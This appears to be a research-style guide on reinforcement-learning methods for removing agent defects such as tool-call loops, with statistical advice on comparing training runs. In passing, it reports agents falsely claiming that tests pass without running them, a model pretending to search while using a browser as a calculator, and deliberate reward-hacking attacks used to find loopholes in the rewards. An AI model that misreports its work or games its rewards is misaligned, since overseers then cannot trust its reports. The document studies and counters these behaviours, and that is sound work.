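A developer can choose the right way to detect a defect and still train on it badly. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeat a tool call and get exactly the same result, so the repeat adds no information. A program can detect this from the action log by ignoring differences in formatting and comparing both the call and the result. Checking on a build again doesn't count as a loop if the output has changed.

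The main tests used Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of programming puzzles that agents solve through many small tool calls. To save space, the system summarised the agent's earlier history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. Loops appeared in 57.3% of tasks with these summaries, compared with 29.0% when the agent could read its full history. The agent was then trained in several ways, all based on the same rule for detecting loops.

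| Training | Tasks with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| One loop-based reward for the whole episode | 47.3 | 25.3 | 13.5 |
| A penalty on each looping action | 15.0 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
| Preference pairs | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.7 |

Moving the penalty from the whole episode to the offending action closes almost four-fifths of the gap between 47.3% and 6.1%, so the gap is not good evidence that preferences suit this defect better than rules. If an episode has 20 actions and 6 of them loop, a single low reward for the episode makes all 20 less likely, including the 14 useful ones. A penalty on each looping action does not penalise the useful ones, which is why *RLVP* attaches penalties to specific actions.

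The preference pairs also supply a better action. In one puzzle, the agent has to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, gets the same one each time, and only later marks that server as visited. The program takes the history just before a repeated search and labels the search as the rejected action and the later marking as the chosen one. DPO trains on 8,000 such pairs. Both the chosen and rejected actions matter, since training the agent only to imitate the chosen ones still left loops in 37.7% of tasks.

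DeLoop uses a deterministic rule with a training method that developers usually associate with preferences. It is not a preference stage in the sense that the principle intends, because no person or judge chose between the options and each pair contrasts single actions, not whole outputs. The comparison between DPO and the penalty methods isn't perfectly even, since the penalty methods generated fresh rollouts while DPO used stored pairs, and each penalty result comes from a single run.

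The DeLoop model loops less partly because it stops sooner. At 250 points where an agent had looped, the untrained model declared the task finished 3.6% of the time and the DeLoop model 24.0%. Shorter episodes give an agent fewer chances to loop, but they don't explain the whole drop, because loops also fell as a share of all actions, from 24.9% to 2.5%. Useful repeats, which return new information, fell too, from 10.6% to 5.8%. The 8-billion-parameter model solved about as many tasks as before, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions each solved about 7 percentage points more.

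If a penalty applies often but the defect barely declines, the developer should suspect this problem before suspecting a faulty detector. The logs should also record how many actions the agent takes and how often it finishes early, so that the developer doesn't mistake giving up for improvement.

### Practising the moment of error

Rules like DeLoop's can't detect many of an agent's mistakes. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) dealt with some of these in a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks by typing computer commands. They first ran the model on 2,017 practice tasks while a stronger model looked for wrong steps. The stronger model found 12,746 wrong steps, 52.1% of which were of eight recurring kinds. The most common kind was making false claims about tests, such as reporting that they pass without running them.

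Training then started just before a known mistake, not at the beginning of a task. To recreate that moment, a program replayed the earlier commands in a fresh environment and discarded the case if any output differed. Only 219 of 640 cases passed. From each of these points, the model generated 16 continuations. The reward was 1 if the final tests passed and a judge, after reading the next five steps, found that the model had avoided the known mistake. Otherwise it was 0.

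The model repeated the targeted mistakes 43% to 57% less often on average in cases it had not practised, depending on which of two judges counted them. It scored 51.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of command-line tasks, while a model trained with the standard recipe scored 47.4%, despite drawing on a much larger set of tasks and using almost three times as many rollouts. The judge contributed 6.5 points to the score, and starting just before the mistakes contributed 7.9. The researchers used the same benchmark to choose which checkpoint to report, so the score may be slightly too high. The two models scored almost the same on another benchmark, at 21.3% and 20.6%.

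DeLoop and MiRL both concentrate training on the point where the agent goes wrong. A program can recognise the loops that DeLoop targets, but MiRL needs a judge to decide whether a claim about tests is false. Using the judge in the same stage as the task reward departs from the principle of leaving such defects to preference alignment, though the question is narrow and the judge reads only a few steps. MiRL also deals with sparse signals, much as the Qwen team did by training on prompts that provoke rare defects.

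One of the eight mistakes, writing commands that don't run, doesn't need a judge, because a rule-based program could often detect it from the error message. Tian and colleagues did not compare the judge with such a program, so their results don't show whether it would have worked as well for that mistake.

### The cost of delay

Under this principle, judgement-requiring defects go unpenalised during the first stage, which can last for thousands of steps. A defect that spreads during that time may be harder to remove later.

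There are two theoretical reasons to expect this, both mainly for defects that become almost universal. One is that GRPO needs groups with both flawed and clean rollouts to remove a defect. If 60% of rollouts have the defect, practically every group of 16 is mixed, which is ideal for removing it. At 99%, only 15% of groups are mixed, and at 99.9%, fewer than 2% are.

The second reason is the KL penalty, since the reference model in a preference stage usually has the habit already. If a habit's rate is a in the reference model and developers want to reduce it to b, the divergence must be at least

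b · ln(b / a) + (1 − b) · ln((1 − b) / (1 − a))

With a KL coefficient of 0.1, as in *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, reducing a habit from 60% of responses to 5% incurs a penalty of at least 0.07 in reward, and reducing it from 99% to 5% incurs at least 0.42. The reward for dropping the habit has to exceed that penalty.

The experimental evidence is indirect and mixed. In distillation experiments by Wang and colleagues, the first stage of training affected how much a model could improve in the second, which was reinforcement learning. Some models first imitated a fixed set of answers from a stronger model. Others wrote their own answers and learned to match the stronger model's probabilities for each next token. One small model scored similarly after either method, but after imitation its choice of words had become much less varied, and it gained less from reinforcement learning. For two larger models,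 longer imitation led to lower final scores.

The type of first stage also affected the boasting about rubrics. The boasting appeared in answers from the model that was first trained by imitation, while the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of answers from the model prepared the other way. This shows that an early stage can leave a model prone to a defect that grows later. However, the researchers varied how the models learned and did not vary how long a defect went unpenalised.

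Other results suggest that late correction can work well. The "Okay" habit grew as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty explicitly covered it, and then declined. DeLoop used one pass over 8,000 pairs to remove most loops from a model that had finished its general training. Neither result covers a habit that went unchecked through a very long stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's work doesn't show whether such a habit can be corrected late, because the team trained R1 from the base model instead of trying to repair R1-Zero.

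Early correction also has a drawback, because later training can undo it. In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues used preference pairs to cut loops to 6.5% of tasks, then fine-tuned the model on successful solutions. Loops rose to 29.7%. Another round of preference pairs reduced them to 2.3%. For loops, correcting last was more effective than correcting only at the start.

None of these studies directly tests how much harder a defect is to remove when the penalty is introduced later. A direct test would introduce the same penalty at different points in the training of copies of one model, and compare how many further steps each copy needs to remove the defect. Until someone runs it, developers can at least track unpenalised defects during the first stage. A defect that levels off at 20% of answers can probably wait for the preference stage, but one that is spreading towards all answers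 is worth correcting while there are still some rollouts without it.

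## Measuring whether the division worked

A developer can test the division by training four copies of the same starting model and changing only the rewards. The step counts below are illustrative.

| Copy | Rewards in steps 1–800 | Rewards in steps 801–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Task reward | Task reward |
| Rules | Task reward and rule penalties | Task reward and rule penalties |
| Joint | Task reward, rule penalties and judge | Task reward, rule penalties and judge |
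| Staged | Task reward and rule penalties | Judge's comparisons of whole outputs |

All four copies should train on the same prompts for the same number of steps. Comparing "rules" with "task only" then measures the effect of the penalties, and comparing "staged" with "joint" measures the effect of delaying the judge.

Ordinary chat requests have no task reward, so the task-only copy would learn nothing from them. The comparison is cleaner if every copy gets the same mathematics or coding problems and the judge assesses the explanations. The joint copy also trains with the judge for five times as many steps as the staged copy. Adding another joint copy, in which the judge scores only a random fifth of the prompts, would help separate the effect of when the judge is used from the effect of how much it is used.

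### What to record

The developer should settle the definition of each defect before training, because the definition can affect the measured rate more than training does. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that 46% of one model's answers contained a repeated 8-gram. Under a stricter definition, which counts loops and whole repeated sentences, the rate was 4–6%. The paper warns against comparing the two figures directly.

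At each checkpoint, the developer should record how often each defect occurs on held-out prompts, the task accuracy, and each reward term separately.

Each penalised defect also needs a second, unrewarded check, as described earlier. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used one in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, where they rewarded a model for reasoning that others could follow. A second model tried to answer each question from the reasoning alone, and the reward was 1 if it gave the same answer as when it also had the question. A policy could cheat by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning after removing any paraphrase of the question. If the policy had been cheating, most of the improvement should have vanished. These scores still rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the task reward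 alone.

Failing to find a significant loss of accuracy is weak evidence that there was none. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and test whether the data rule out a larger one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits, and also compares two sets of outputs from the same model to confirm that the method finds no difference where none exists. Ruling out a loss of more than one point from an accuracy of 80% takes about 20,000 answers per copy (with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test). Using the same questions for every copy and averaging several answers to each can reduce this number considerably. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such methods can detect differences several times smaller.

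Finally, readers should compare answers from different copies, shown in random order, without knowing which copy wrote each answer. Distinguishing a 55% preference for one copy from an even split with 80% power takes about 780 comparisons. As with preference data, some comparisons should use only pairs in which both answers are correct.

### How many outputs to check

To detect a change in prevalence from p₁ to p₂, the number of outputs needed from each copy is approximately

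n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 outputs per copy. The developer would then expect about 46 flawed outputs from one copy and 23 from the other.

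| Fall in prevalence | Outputs needed per copy |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% to 0.25% | 9,400 |
| 0.81% to 0.66% | 51,000 |

The last row uses rates from Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*. They measured how often a small model unexpectedly wrote Chinese after fine-tuning, and again after further training with GRPO.

An unreliable detector raises these numbers. Suppose a judge catches 90% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, like the judge in the earlier example. A fall in true prevalence from 2% to 1% then lowers the share of flagged outputs only from 6.7% to 5.85%, and detecting it takes about 12,800 outputs per copy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction for estimating the true rate:

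true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The developer should measure the judge's error rates separately for each copy. If the false-alarm rate is 5% on one copy's outputs and 4% on another's, using 5% for both would make a defect rate that stayed at 2% seem to fall to 0.8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that sharing one set of error rates between models can bias comparisons in this way.

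Four copies allow six pairwise comparisons, so the chance of at least one false positive is higher than 5%. Dividing the 5% significance level by six to correct for this raises the number of outputs needed per copy from 2,300 to about 3,600. *evalci*, a software library for comparing models (Chandrahas, 2026), covers several other adjustments, including Holm's method, which is less strict because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result.

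If every copy answers the same prompts, McNemar's test can compare two copies using only the prompts on which exactly one of them produces the defect. Suppose one copy has 46 flawed outputs and another has 23, and both fail on 15 of the same prompts. The test then compares the 31 prompts on which only the first copy fails with the 8 on which only the second does. The p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal) is below 0.001, compared with about 0.005 if the developer ignores the pairing.

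Several outputs from one prompt provide less information than the same number from different prompts. Suppose a tenth of prompts produce a defect a fifth of the time and the rest never do. Ten outputs from each of 230 prompts, 2,300 in total, then give about as much information about the overall 2% rate as one output from each of 870 prompts. The analysis should therefore resample whole prompts, not individual outputs.

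These calculations compare finished models and ignore variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned the same model three times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the share of answers missing the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. They estimate that detecting a 6.3-point difference in accuracy with 90% power would take about 11 runs per arm. Few developers can train that many, but repeating the training of at least the two most important copies would show whether a small difference is worth taking seriously.

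### Prompts that provoke rare defects

The table shows why developers use prompts chosen to provoke a rare defect. If the prompts raise the defect's rate to 20%, 200 outputs per copy are enough to detect a halving of that rate. The developer should choose these prompts before training and keep them separate from any provoking prompts used in training.

In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that its error rates on challenging prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". On challenging prompts about harassment, 17.8% of responses broke the rules. On ordinary traffic, the estimate was about 0.056% of conversation turns, over 300 times lower.

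Prompts meant to provoke a defect can wrongly predict whether it will become more or less common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. One used challenging prompts. The other took ordinary conversations with an earlier model and had the model under test write a new final reply. For types of misbehaviour whose rates later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, and the ordinary conversations 92%.

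Developers without their own traffic can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on it were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Even with recent traffic, the method underestimated one misbehaviour, using a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search, by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most such errors to differences between the test software and the live product.

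It therefore makes sense to provoke a defect during training and measure how often it normally occurs on other prompts. Deng and colleagues tracked endless repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the repetition only slightly. They then added one deliberately repetitive rollout to each group, produced by amplifying the model's internal features associated with repetition. The repetition rate fell sharply at all three model sizes tested, although scores on other benchmarks were mixed.

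### A test on Greek reasoning

Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested the rule-based half of the principle. They fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek, then trained one of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised the share of Greek questions on which this model reasoned mainly in Greek from 0% to 98%.

Three defects remained. The model omitted the requested answer line in 24.1% of its responses, put the answer in the part reserved for reasoning in 3.5%, and obeyed an instruction to reason in English about a Greek question only 44.8% of the time. The researchers used five rule-based rewards:

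- *Correctness* compared the final answer with the key, allowing for Greek number formats, in which 17.500 means seventeen and a half thousand.
- *Language consistency* checked that the reasoning was in the language of the question, or in another language if the prompt asked for one.
- *Format* checked for the requested answer line.
- *Termination* checked that the response ended within the token limit. An unfinished response also earned nothing for correctness.
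- *Obedience* checked whether the model followed explicit instructions about the reasoning language.

Before training, the researchers tried to exploit these rewards with 28 attacks. Some responses gave only an answer line, listed many possible answers, or hid English inside code blocks. The attacks exposed three loopholes in a draft of the reward, including one that gave full marks to fluent Greek text with no calculation. The researchers therefore gave credit for language and format only if the reasoning contained an intermediate value other than the answer. In a pilot run, they also found that the program had never received the instructions about language, so the obedience reward was always zero. No attack could have exposed this, and the training program no longer starts if those instructions are missing.

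The experiment compared four training arms, using the same 2,000 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and the same random seed. One arm used rewards for correctness, format and termination. Two others added either the language reward or the obedience reward, and a control arm received random rewards.

The decision rules were set before training. At least 97% of the reasoning on Greek questions had to remain in Greek. To count as fixed, missing answer lines had to fall below 10% and misplaced answers to 1.5% or less. Obedience would be called "trainable" only if it rose by at least 15 points to at least 60%, while the model still obeyed the opposite instruction at least 80% of the time. A rise of less than 5 points would count as no effect. If the random-reward arm matched a trained arm on any measure, the claim for that measure would be withdrawn.

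The paper includes the results, which come from 5,156 held-out Greek questions and separate tests of obedience.

| Arm | Reasoning in Greek (%) | Accuracy (%) | Missing answer line (%) | Misplaced answer (%) | Obeys "reason in English" (%) | Obeys "reason in Greek" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 97.98 | 73.7 | 24.1 | 3.53 | 44.8 | 83.7 |
| Random rewards | 98.06 | 74.0 | 22.1 | 3.61 | 44.1 | 83.8 |
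| Correctness, format and termination | 98.22 | 77.2 | 2.5 | 0.00 | 48.8 | 84.7 |
| With language reward | 98.02 | 77.2 | 5.6 | 0.04 | 45.9 | 84.5 |
| With obedience reward | 98.27 | 77.0 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 53.9 | 85.7 |

Reinforcement learning met the researchers' own criteria for fixing both format defects. Each arm had only one run, but all three trained arms ended far below the random-reward arm, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Training raised obedience by 9.1 points, but this was short of their target. They don't count the rise in accuracy as a gain, because it is smaller than the 7.7-point range across their three fine-tuning runs.

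The language reward made no useful difference, at least over this short training run. The reasoning was already almost entirely in Greek and stayed that way without the reward. A developer with these results could reasonably drop the reward but keep tracking the language of the reasoning.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the format reward, because no arm used the correctness reward alone. The correctness reward checked for the answer in the requested line, so it may have fixed much of the format problem by itself. The study also had no judge or preference stage, and nobody read the reasoning to assess its quality. The results therefore support using reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for these defects, but can't show whether leaving the other defects until later is better.

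The researchers also retested the starting model and found answer lines missing from only 1.1% of responses, compared with 24% in the first test. A default setting had switched off the model's reasoning then, so they had measured the wrong mode. Without the retest, they might have compared two different modes and attributed the difference to training.

### When to move a defect

A rule penalty that lowers accuracy by more than the agreed limit should be weakened or replaced with a judge. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason concisely, tried penalising repeated three-token sequences, and accuracy fell by about 5%, 8% and 9% on three mathematics benchmarks. The paper suggests using a smaller penalty or penalising only longer sequences, and both are worth trying before dropping the rule. If accuracy still falls, some of the repetition may be useful. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that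 a repetition penalty lowered accuracy by 0.4 points in their original model but by 9.7 points in their fine-tuned model, and concluded that the repeated passages were part of how the fine-tuned model reasoned.

A rule is also unnecessary if the preference stage removes the defect without it. In *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), training against a general reward model cut the share of programming answers that ran past the length limit from 5.27% to 0.38%, but that paper doesn't compare this with a rule penalty. The four copies can't show whether the preference stage is enough either, because every copy with a judge also has rule penalties. Testing this requires another copy that trains on the task reward alone and then goes through the preference stage.

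A defect should move from judgement to a rule when a program agrees with blind human readers on new outputs, including those from a model trained against that program. If the program fails this test, the developer can still move the judge into the first stage, provided the jointly trained copy has fewer defects than the one trained in stages, readers like its answers at least as much, and its accuracy stays within the agreed limit.
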